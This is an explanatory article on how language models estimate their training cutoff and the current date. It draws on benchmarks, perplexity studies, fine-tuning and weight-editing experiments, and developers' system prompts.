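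LLMLagBench and Jia's test use different questions and methods, and both put Gemini 2.5 Flash's training cutoff at June 2024, seven months before the date Google gives. Google may have trained the model on data up to January 2025 but taught it, through post-training examples, to answer as if its knowledge ended in mid-2024. The model gives July 2024 when asked for its cutoff, and it declined 99 percent of the LLMLagBench questions about events after June. Neither test can rule out this explanation.

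Refusals can also lower a model's average score well before its training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, long before its stated cutoff, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and added selected later material. But the refusal rate also rose in February 2023, from 28.7 to 46.8 percent. If each refusal scored 0, the questions it answered averaged about 1.75 both before (1.25 ÷ 0.713) and after (0.93 ÷ 0.532), so the model was just as accurate when it answered. The additional refusals could reflect patchier knowledge or more caution.

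*TiEBe* (2025), a test of models' recall of notable events around the world, found a similar case in Sabiá-3. The model's developer lists 2023 as its cutoff, yet the model declined to answer unusually many questions about earlier events.

A prompt can sometimes get around a refusal. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when Biden met Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt telling it that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 in San Francisco. Paleka and colleagues do not call this proof that the model knew of the meeting, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

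Pęzik and colleagues argue that refusals do little harm to their method, because consistent refusals and consistent wrong answers both show up as a drop. They compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a version of it that had further pretraining. The original attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got all of them wrong. The other version guessed far more often and earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions after its cutoff, and PELT still found the boundary. This shows that the algorithm can handle both refusals and guesses, but it doesn't help with a model that refuses to answer questions it could have answered.

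### Asking the model directly

Pęzik and colleagues list both the developer's stated training cutoff and the model's own answer for 23 of the 35 models in LLMLagBench. Seventeen models gave an earlier date than their developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. Some errors were large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered September 2022, while its developer stated April 2024, and GPT-4o mini's answer was two years early.

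Ordinary training text doesn't include the date its collection stopped, so a model has to get its answer from another source. One possible source is the prompt. Four of the six matching answers came from Llama models, and Llama's chat template prints the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" directly above today's date, according to *The Date You Didn't Set*. If the testers' software applied that template, the Llama 3 models only had to copy the cutoff date.

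The templates for Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 also include a line stating the training cutoff, so it is odd that both sizes of gpt-oss answered September 2021. Either the test ran without that line or the models did not use it. September 2021 is OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, so gpt-oss may have been repeating an older chatbot's answer from its training text.

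Post-training can also teach a model its cutoff as a fact, which seems to have worked for GPT-5. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' claims to know something match what they know. They are interested in finance, where researchers test a model by having it "predict" past prices and need to be sure it hasn't already seen them.

One test uses 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. One version of each question offers only the possible answers, such as 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 or 2.8 percent for inflation in June 2023. Because the model has to pick one, it can't refuse to answer a question it could get right. Another version offers every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value".

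A model could do well on such questions by assuming that nothing changes from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, leaving out figures for which this works and weighting the interest-rate outcomes equally. Guessing scores about 27 percent. They put the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 accuracy and chance.

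| Model | Accuracy ends | Claims to know end | Model's answer | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 gives its training cutoff correctly to within a month, but it is much worse at judging which individual facts it knows. It said it didn't know 46 percent of the facts from the period its training data covers, then chose the correct value for 75 percent of those. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

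Such an answer isn't necessarily dishonest. Picking the right price from four options takes less knowledge than recalling it, and a person with a strong hunch might also decline to call it knowledge. Still, a model that found its cutoff by checking what it remembers should have done better than this. Qian and colleagues conclude that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they believe is their cutoff, regardless of what they retain. Llama 3.3 fits that conclusion, since its accuracy on these facts falls close to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it keeps claiming to know them for another seven quarters.

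Changing the threshold left the gap for Llama about the same but widened the gap for GPT-4o from one quarter to six quarters, so only the larger differences in this table deserve much weight.

### Which version of a page does a model know?

The idea that a model's real cutoff can differ from the published one goes back to Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They worked with open base models from 2021 to 2024, which researchers can examine more closely than a chatbot because the models' probabilities are accessible. Their method rests on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

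perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Text that resembles the training data tends to have lower perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent, and averaged the rest by month. Because the pages are the same every month, differences between months come mainly from which version the model was trained on. They define the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best.

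Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset from 2020, best match Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. Newer models are further off. RedPajama's training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matches versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's web data runs to February 2023, but the model best matches versions from around January 2020, even though its developers had removed every page from Wikipedia's own site.

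To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for near-copies of the 5,000 pages and matched each one to the closest monthly version. They found two causes.

One reason is that web crawls contain old text. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that takes regular snapshots of the web. A 2023 snapshot contains whatever was online that year, including Wikipedia articles that someone copied to another site in 2016 and never updated. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data was older than 2023.

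The other is the removal of duplicates. Developers delete repeated documents so that models don't memorize them, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. One dataset still contained exact duplicates. Old versions of Wikipedia articles therefore accumulate, while the fresh copy of Wikipedia appears only once. The Pile avoided this problem because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, the sharp match with March 2020 disappeared and the best match moved earlier.

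A model's stated cutoff can therefore be later than its version of a particular source. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice, when the model's version of the tax code dates from 2022. The best-matching month is also a poor estimate of the last thing a model knows. If a model read ten copies of a page from 2019 and one from 2023, the best match would be near 2019, though the model may well have learned the newer facts too. This would explain why, in the comparison by van Adrichem and colleagues, this method's estimates were much further from the stated cutoffs than the associative year was.

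### One model, several cutoffs

The three tests of when the large Llama 3 models' knowledge ends disagree by more than two years. LLMLagBench puts the end of their knowledge of the news in September 2023. Jia's test gives December 2023 for Llama 3.1 70B, and Qian and colleagues' test of financial facts gives the second quarter of 2021 for Llama 3.3 70B.

These results can all be right. A major news story appears in thousands of documents within days, and it takes less text to learn that the market fell in a given month than the exact yield on a ten-year bond. Llama 3.3 got only 32 percent of the economic figures right over the whole period, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Jia recommends measuring the cutoff on the task at hand, since a boundary found with news questions may not apply to a test on share prices.

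Training in stages could also give one model several cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues interpret the multiple cuts in their results as marks of pretraining, continued pretraining and post-training. Their results give some reason to doubt this. Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine companies, have a cut between February 12 and 26, 2023, and it would be strange if all nine companies had changed their training data within the same two weeks. Four models from three companies share a cut on September 3, 2023, and two of them are the Llama 70B models.

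The cause is more likely something the models have in common. The questions may get harder at those points, or the web text that all these companies use may become sparser. This weakens the Llama estimate, because a cut that also appears in models from OpenAI and Anthropic isn't good evidence of when Meta stopped collecting data.

### Knowledge past the stated date

In most of these errors, a model's knowledge covers less than its stated cutoff implies. Knowledge from after the stated cutoff is a worse problem for someone testing a model's forecasts, because a model trained on text about an event can appear to predict it.

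Paleka and colleagues explain how a model can know about events after its published cutoff. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to promise that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the pretraining data, while the preference data that developers use in post-training (people's judgments about which of two answers is better) can contain newer information.

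OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's training cutoff as September 2021. The model's LLMLagBench scores drop that month, but they drop again in April 2022, which suggests it has some knowledge of the months between. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developer's summary of the training data mentions material collected up to about May 2025, according to *Re-Search*. Jia measured a cutoff of July 2025. The two dates don't necessarily conflict, because the summary's date applies only to some of the data.

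A system prompt can also tell a model about events after its training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported version of the system prompt for Anthropic's claude.ai, which told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025.

Paleka and colleagues recommend adding a few months to the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. If the developer doesn't change the weights or the system prompt after release, neither can contain information about later events. The two rules give closer dates as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two months after its stated cutoff, so a three-month buffer ends after the release date.

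## Why do models tend to place themselves too early, and what would a good guess be?

When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its training cutoff, it gave a date a year too early. If a model makes this mistake and also assumes that no time has passed since its cutoff, the two errors add up in its guess at the current date.

Van Adrichem and colleagues cite an example that the programmer Simon Willison posted in September 2025. He asked Nano Banana, a Google image model, for key events of December 2024, and it replied that this date was in the future. The model's documented cutoff was June 2025, so it had placed the present about six months or more before the end of its training data, and at least nine months before the day he asked.

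A model underestimates its training cutoff largely because people keep writing about any period after it ends, so the last months before the cutoff are underrepresented in its training data. It also assumes the current date is its cutoff, because its training data includes nothing from the later months when it is in use.

### Why the last months look thin

People keep writing about a month long after it ends. An earthquake in March produces news reports that week, damage estimates in the summer, engineering papers a year or two later and anniversary articles every March after that. If a developer stops collecting data in June, most of what people will eventually write about that spring doesn't exist yet.

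As an example with invented numbers, suppose people publish 100 documents about each month's events during that month and 20 more in every month afterward. The table shows how many documents a developer could collect by two different dates.

| Subject of the documents | Collected by end of June 2026 | Collected by end of June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 580 | 1,060 |
| June 2025 | 340 | 820 |
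| December 2025 | 220 | 700 |
| June 2026 | 100 | 580 |

A model trained on the first collection has almost six times as much training text about June 2024 as about June 2026, even if the two months were equally eventful. If it estimates its cutoff from the months that its data covers well, it will pick a date that is too early. A model trained two years later will have as much text about June 2026 as the first model had about June 2024.

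Real coverage surely doesn't grow this steadily, and actual figures are hard to find. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) comes closest to providing them, with disaster records that a language model extracted from 10,000 documents about disaster risk. Of the documents with a readable publication year, 73.1 percent were published between 2010 and 2021, and they supplied a similar share of the disaster records. If people wrote only about recent disasters, about the same share of the disasters would have happened in those years, but only 44.8 percent did.

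This fits the idea that writing about an event goes on for years, but the evidence is indirect. More than a third of the documents have no usable publication year, and institutions return to famous disasters more often than bloggers return to an old phone release. A better measurement would count the documents about a single month at regular intervals afterward.

The growth of the web has the opposite effect, because people publish more every year. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used samples of 10,000 documents to estimate when the text in several training datasets was written. RedPajama and OSCAR consisted mostly of documents from the five years before September 2023, while other datasets had a larger share from the early 2010s and before. So some models are trained on plenty of recently written text. But a page written in 2023 may be about a film from 2019, so recent writing also adds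 to what a model knows about earlier years.

Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives some idea of how long the thinly covered period at the end of the training data is. For five models, it lists both the date the training data ends and the earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is "reliable". The two dates are between one and six months apart. The gap is longest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has training data to July 2025 and reliable knowledge to January 2025.

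For the newer Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the same month for both dates. The company may have covered the last months better or changed how it chooses the reliable date. Jia's test of market knowledge found that Claude Sonnet 5's recall ended three months before its stated cutoff, which suggests that the problem persists in at least some models from 2026.

Thin coverage could also explain why the verb test usually gives a date that is too early. In data that ends in December 2023, people have had only a year to write "In 2022 there were", but a decade or more to write "In 2022 there will be". Old copies of web pages also make the estimate earlier.

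### Old answers to current questions

The same bias affects the facts a model gives. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Set the Clock*, mainly in Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose pretraining data ends in September 2022. They used GPT-4 to turn Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. A question might ask for the current champion of a sports league.

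The researchers compared each of the model's answers with the correct answer for every year in that period, using the F1 score, which measures how many words two answers share. The model seems to answer as though the current year were the one with the highest average score. For the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, that year was 2019, about three years before its cutoff.

The model scored only 17.2 for 2022, but 55.9 when Zhao and colleagues gave each answer its best score against any year. The second measure is generous, because the average test question has about 17 different answers and a wrong answer may share words with one of them. Even so, many of the model's answers seem to have been correct at some time other than 2022.

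They then tried to move the model to a later year by prompting and by fine-tuning. The prompt named the year and included five examples with answers from that year. The fine-tuning used 5,000 questions paired with that year's answers, with no date in the text.

| Llama 2 70B | Score on 2021's answers | Score on 2022's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Prompted to answer as of 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
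| Fine-tuned on 2022's answers | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 2021's answers | 29.2 | 20.8 |

Fine-tuning on 2022's answers raised the score for that year by 62 percent, from 17.2 to 27.9. Zhao and colleagues chose the 5,000 training questions that Llama 2 was already best at answering correctly when given ten attempts, so the training was meant to teach the model which of its answers to give. Several checks support that interpretation. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the improvement was no larger for questions that resembled the training questions. Fine-tuning on answers from random years also didn't move the model toward the present.

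Llama 2 had therefore learned some newer answers that it didn't give by default. But recent years remained harder even after this training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of the model, each on answers from a different year between 2010 and 2023. When each copy was tested on its own year, the 2019 copy scored highest. They suspect that the pretraining text contained too little about the latest facts, but they couldn't check because Meta hasn't disclosed exactly what Llama 2 was trained on.

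Newer models show the same habit before post-training. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues got mostly outdated answers from the OLMo 2 base models. Ordinary SFT made those answers more current, even though it was not aimed at dates. Post-training now seems to do part of what Zhao and colleagues did on purpose, though it also teaches models to avoid such questions.

### From the cutoff to today

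To get from the cutoff to a good guess at today's date, a model has to allow for the gap before its release and for the length of time it will be in use. If people use the model equally often on every day of that period, then

average date of use = cutoff + gap before release + ½ × period of use

If a model is released five months after its training cutoff and used for 12 months, users' questions arrive between 5 and 17 months after the cutoff, with an average of 5 + 6 = 11 months.

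A model that assumes the current date is its training cutoff is always at least five months off, and its average error is 11 months. A model that adds 11 months to its cutoff is never more than six months off, and its average error is three months. The improvement comes from allowing for how developers release and use models, and requires no new information about the world.

People more often want the year than the month. With the same gap and period of use, the share of questions that arrive in each calendar year depends on the month in which the data ends:

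| Data ends at the end of | Same year as the cutoff | Next year | Year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| March | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| June | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| September | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| December | 0% | 58% | 42% |

For nearly every cutoff, a model's best single guess for the current year is the calendar year after the one in which its training data ends. A model with data to June 2026 should guess 2027, because 2026 will be right for only one month in twelve that it is in use.

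The result depends on its inputs, which vary. Anthropic's documentation contains enough dates to calculate the midpoint of the period of use for particular models. For models still in service, the table uses the earliest date Anthropic may retire them.

| Model | Data ends | Period of use | Middle of the period | Months after data ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 29, 2025 to November 30, 2026 | End of April 2026 | 9 |
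| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 to June 9, 2027 or later | December 2026 or later | 10 or more |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 to September 1, 2027 or later | March 2027 or later | 8 or more |

Each extra month of use moves the guess later by half a month. If a model is released five months after its cutoff and used for two years, the average question arrives 17 months after the cutoff and the last one after 29. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 11 retired models whose names include a date, which is a reasonable stand-in for the release date. Measured from that date, Anthropic kept them in service for 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so some of these models may have stayed in use longer on those platforms.

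Half the average period of use is 7.9 months, which is a little too early as a guess because models that stay in use longer also answer more questions. If all 11 models had received the same number of questions per day, the average question would have come 8.4 months after release.

For each month that a model underestimates its training cutoff, it needs to add another month to reach a good guess of the current date. For example, the middle of Sonnet 4.5's period of use came nine months after its training data ended, but 15 months after January 2025, which Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. If the model took January 2025 as its cutoff and added nine months, it would guess October 2025, just after its release. If it added nothing, it would guess a date eight months before its release.

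Models usually guess too early when they estimate their training cutoff, so a model relying on its own impression should add a few months to that estimate before using it to work out the current date. A model that learned its official cutoff in post-training doesn't need this adjustment, unless the developer taught it a cautiously early date.

A model's use isn't spread evenly over time. Many customers switch to a new model within weeks of its release, which concentrates use of the old one in its early months and makes the right guess earlier. But chat products usually supply the date, so the questions that call for a guess come mostly from programmers using the API. Some of them keep a product on one model until the developer withdraws it, which makes the right guess later. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active on December 5, 2026, 21 months after its reliable cutoff of February 2025.

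A model with public weights can stay in use indefinitely, because anyone with a copy can run it and the developer can't retire it. Such a model should therefore guess an even later date. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b about a year after its stated cutoff, so a guess of 11 months after the cutoff would have been too early even on the day of release.

### Why a guess is better than a refusal

A model with no clock can still narrow down the date. If its data runs to June 2026, it can rule out 2024 and give good odds on 2027. Replying only that it can't know the date is accurate, and a developer may prefer that to a confident mistake, but it leaves out what the model can infer and isn't much use to the person asking.

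Refusing to name the year also leaves the model's assumption in place. The model still needs a year if the user then asks it to work out the age of someone born in 1990 or search for the best laptops on sale. If it hasn't settled on a sensible one, it will probably use the year that was current in its SFT data, and the user won't see that it made a choice.

A useful answer from the model with data to June 2026 would be, "It's probably around May 2027. I can't see a clock, and my training data ends in mid-2026, so it could be anywhere from late 2026 to late 2027." This gives the user a year, shows how much to trust it, and makes it easy to correct. If the user insists on a single year, "2027" is a better reply than "I don't know".

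A guess can do harm when the exact day matters, as with a filing deadline. In that case the model should look up the date if it has a tool for doing so, or ask for it. The model can still give its best guess when it does either.

The direction of the error also matters. A model that places itself too early presents old facts as current, such as naming a minister who has since resigned. One that places itself too late warns that the minister may have changed when nothing has changed, which is a smaller nuisance. This is a reason to lean towards a later date when a question is about the state of the world. It doesn't apply to arithmetic such as working out someone's age, where one year too high is as wrong as one year too low.

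### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes the system prompt it uses on claude.ai and in its apps. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. The prompt tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date, which Anthropic's software fills in along with the time.

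This instruction directly addresses the second error by separating the time of the model's knowledge from the time of the conversation. The prompt also covers how to handle the months in between. When someone asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, mention that this may be out of date, and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't check.

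The prompt also covers conversations in which the user switches models partway through. An earlier message that gives a different cutoff may then be correct, because another model wrote it.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends that programmers add two instructions to the system prompt for Gemini 3 Flash. One tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." The other states that the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The first recommendation suggests that without a reminder, Gemini 3 Flash tends to search for an earlier year even when the prompt includes the date.

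These two lines also show how far the real gap can be from the one in the worked example. All of 2026 falls between 11 and 23 months after the end of January 2025, so a guess of 11 months would suit only the first days of the year. The reminder also goes out of date. A program that still includes it on January 1, 2027 will give the model the wrong year, which will contradict the correct date if the program supplies that too. Software that fills in the year automatically, as Anthropic's does, avoids this.

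Both sets of instructions assume that someone supplies the date. A developer could cover conversations without one in a sentence or two that give the cutoff, the expected release date, the usual period of use and the month to assume if there are no other clues. Because the developer plans the release and decides when to withdraw the model, it can work this out better than the model can. The developer would have to teach the rule in post-training, because programmers who leave out the date often leave out the system prompt too.

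## What changes when the prompt states the date?

A chatbot with today's date in its prompt will usually give that date when asked, but it may still choose verb tenses and recall facts as if it were an earlier year.

### Who supplies the date

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's chat apps give Claude the date at the start of every conversation. In its API, the programmer decides whether to include the date. *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (tanaikech, 2025) describes a similar difference in Google's products, tested in June 2025. The web version of Gemini gave the right date and time, while the API did so only if the request included them.

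Programmers can't always tell from their own code whether a model has the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 gave the correct date through OpenAI's API even with an empty system prompt, because the company's servers add the date.

A model can use the date to estimate how much time has passed since its training data ended, but not to learn what happened in that time, so some developers also add news to the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the page that publishes Claude Opus 5's system prompt, includes the November 9 version of that prompt. This version treats the cutoff and the date as the Fable 5.1 prompt does, but it also states that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. It adds that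 Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

Willison notes that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the US president and had taken office on January 20, 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026.

A prompt that fills in the date automatically can still contain other text that goes out of date. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the July 24 version of the Opus 5 prompt, which explains that some questions meant for Fable 5 go to Opus 5 instead and remarks that "it's very recent!" The remark was still in the prompt on November 9.

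Copying prompts causes similar trouble. *Break an Agent task down with structured prompting*, a guide from the browser company Tabbit, takes the prompt lines Google suggested for Gemini 3 Flash and uses them with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of those lines gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff.

### The stated year follows and the verbs mostly don't

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the effect of stating the date by putting "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt for every year from 1900 to 2250. For each one, they asked the model what year it was and found the year at which its verbs switch from past tense to present or future.

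One experiment compared two copies of OLMo2-1B that went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except that one was trained with the system prompt "The current year is 2023".

| OLMo2-1B | Names the prompted year | Average error in the named year | Verbs switch at the prompted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without a date line | 50.7% | 6.82 years | 1.4% |
| SFT with a date line | 94.6% | 0.45 years | 1.7% |

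The model learned to read the year from the prompt, even when the prompt gave a year other than 2023. It could have learned to always answer 2023, since every date line in training gave that year. Adding a date line to the SFT examples nearly doubled the rate of correct answers, so it is an easy fix for developers.

Stating the date barely changed the verbs. The 1.4 and 1.7 percent are five and six correct years out of 351, and a model that ignored the prompt would get one right by chance. The switch always came between 2019 and 2030, whatever date the prompt gave.

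This test is harsher than ordinary use because it counts a miss of one year as a failure, and nobody will run this model in most of its target years. A chatbot in service needs to place the present one to three years past its cutoff, and the overall percentages are a poor measure of that ability. Among the eight target years with individual results, 2029 is the closest to ordinary use. When the prompt gave 2029, both copies named that year and switched tense there. But the verbs switched at 2024 when the prompt gave 2041 and at 2030 when it gave 2058, so the match at 2029 may be luck.

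Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting experiment on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 and on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, without retraining them.

| Model | Names the prompted year | Verbs switch at the prompted year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
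| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen3.5 4B and 9B show the clearest split between the year a model names and the verbs it uses. Both named all 351 prompted years correctly, but their verbs matched the year in only two and four cases, respectively. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B matched the prompted year more often with their verbs than with their answers, which is unexpected if a model's stated year is easier to change than its verbs.

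The system prompt also influences Qwen3.5 27B, whose verb tenses matched exactly in more than half of the cases across three and a half centuries. Prompts leave tense almost unchanged in OLMo2-1B and a few other small models, but this finding weakens for some larger ones. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 9-billion-weight Qwen did much worse than the 2-billion-weight one. Nobody has run this test on the largest commercial models, and these results show no trend to extrapolate from.

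### Changing the weights instead

A developer can also try to change the date a model assumes by changing the model itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on OLMo2-1B and tested the results with no year in the prompt.

One method was the year-shifted SFT that had reliably moved the stated year. The other was weight editing, which calculates a small, targeted change to the weights of a few layers so that the model completes particular sentences differently. To change the stated year, the researchers used ROME, which edits a single fact, and trained it on sentences ending in "The current year is". To change the verbs, they used a related technique, MEMIT, which edits many associations at once. They trained it on fragments such as "During 1995 he" and tested it on the usual "In 1995 there", so it couldn't succeed by memorizing the test wording.

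Each cell gives the year the model stated, followed by the year at which its verbs switched.

| Target year | Year-shifted SFT | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
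| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed only the behavior it targeted. After the stated year was edited, the model gave the target year every time, but its verbs still switched tense between 2020 and 2023. Editing the verbs moved that switch to within six years of every target, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year.

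This makes sense if the two years depend on separate associations. ROME changes what follows "The current year is" but not which verb follows "In 2015 there". MEMIT changes the links between individual years and verbs, which don't determine the answer to "What year is it?" A developer could apply both edits to one model, although van Adrichem and colleagues report them only separately. The two years would then agree, but updating one later would still not update the other.

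Year-shifted SFT seems to have come closer, at least for 2029, 2041 and 2058. The shifted data probably worked for those years because it put past-tense verbs next to years that the pretraining text seldom mentions. Shifting backward would require the model to treat 2010 as the future, contrary to its pretraining text. Shifting by 200 years moves most of the examples past 2100 and leaves the years just after 2022 unchanged.

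Those three successes look worse on a second measure, which scores the verbs in every year and not only the first switch. If *c* is the target year, the correct tense is past for years before *c* and present or future from *c* on. The score is

associative cross-entropy = average over all years *y* of −ln p*ᵧ*(correct tense)

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives both tenses equal probability for every year scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues edited for verb tense scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The year-shifted models scored 0.81 for 2029, 1.24 for 2041 and 1.52 for 2058, all worse than the equal-probability score.

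For 2041, the model correctly favored the past tense in every year up to 2039, so each of those years adds at most 0.69 to the total. The average over the whole range is 1.24, so the model must have given the correct tense a probability of about 20 percent or less in a typical year after 2041. It switched to the present or future in 2040 but then mostly went back to "was" and "were".

### A correct date and an old map

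Most users care more about facts than about verb tense. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests whether models that have learned about a change use that knowledge. Its test case is Vietnam's reform of July 1, 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 and merged Bình Dương province into Ho Chi Minh City.

At least 20 of the 67 models tested knew about the reform. When asked about old addresses with no date or other hint, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of answers. Adding only a date after the reform raised that share to as much as 100 percent. These models had learned both the old and new provinces, but used the old ones unless something in the question pointed to the present.

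In a follow-up on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, where developers normally put it. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. When models could reason and the question itself began with an "as of" date, 7 of 8 never gave only the old province.

Those two results differ in both the position of the date and the use of reasoning. But Phan and Nguyen also tested the same date in both positions, and most models gave fewer outdated answers when it was in the question than when it was in the system prompt. They added this comparison after seeing their main results and ran each test once, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

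The test question is ambiguous, because someone who gives an address in a district that no longer exists might want the province it belonged to at the time. A model could know that it is 2026 and still answer for the address's period, in which case the test would measure how the model interprets the question. An "as of" date removes the ambiguity, but a date in the system prompt doesn't. The ambiguity probably explains some of the outdated answers, but they still don't help a user who wants to send a parcel today.

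Position also matters because, according to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, in complex requests the model may drop certain instructions that come too early. The guide recommends putting the most important instructions at the end. It also warns that a model may "revert to its training data" when a prompt contradicts what it learned.

Results for other subjects vary. Phan and Nguyen cite experiments in which Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested four open base models on who holds various positions. The models preferred the earlier holder in 4.1 to 10.3 percent of the handovers tested, even though they could recall the later one. One line giving the date corrected 61 to 81 percent of those cases. In other experiments that Phan and Nguyen cite, a line with both the date and the cutoff brought mostly small gains. A date can only help a model choose between answers it has already learned, so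 it should help most with changes that happened shortly before the cutoff.

### Searches, long tasks and ages

A model that can search the web doesn't depend on its outdated training data, but it still has to decide which results are current. Phan and Nguyen describe RT-QA (2026), a Chinese-language test that requires agents to look things up on live websites. The agents had the current time in their system prompt but still ended up using older dates from the pages they found. Google suggests reminding Gemini 3 Flash to use the provided year in its searches, which addresses a related mistake.

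A date given at the start of a conversation becomes wrong if the conversation lasts for days. An agent that checked a share price yesterday should check it again before acting, but it need not recheck the height of a mountain. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studied when agents call tools in conversations where time passes, and found significant mismatches between their choices and people's sense of how much time matters. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) attributes such failures partly to agents treating each turn largely on its own, which lets dates established earlier drift. It recommends adding software that stores events with their times and checks new answers against them.

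Measurements of wrong ages and missed deadlines are scarcer, partly because test builders leave such questions out. *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual test of how well systems judge answers based on retrieved documents, used a language model to filter out such questions after a pilot question about the age of the AI researcher Yann LeCun left it unclear whether an answer that was right at training time should count as correct.

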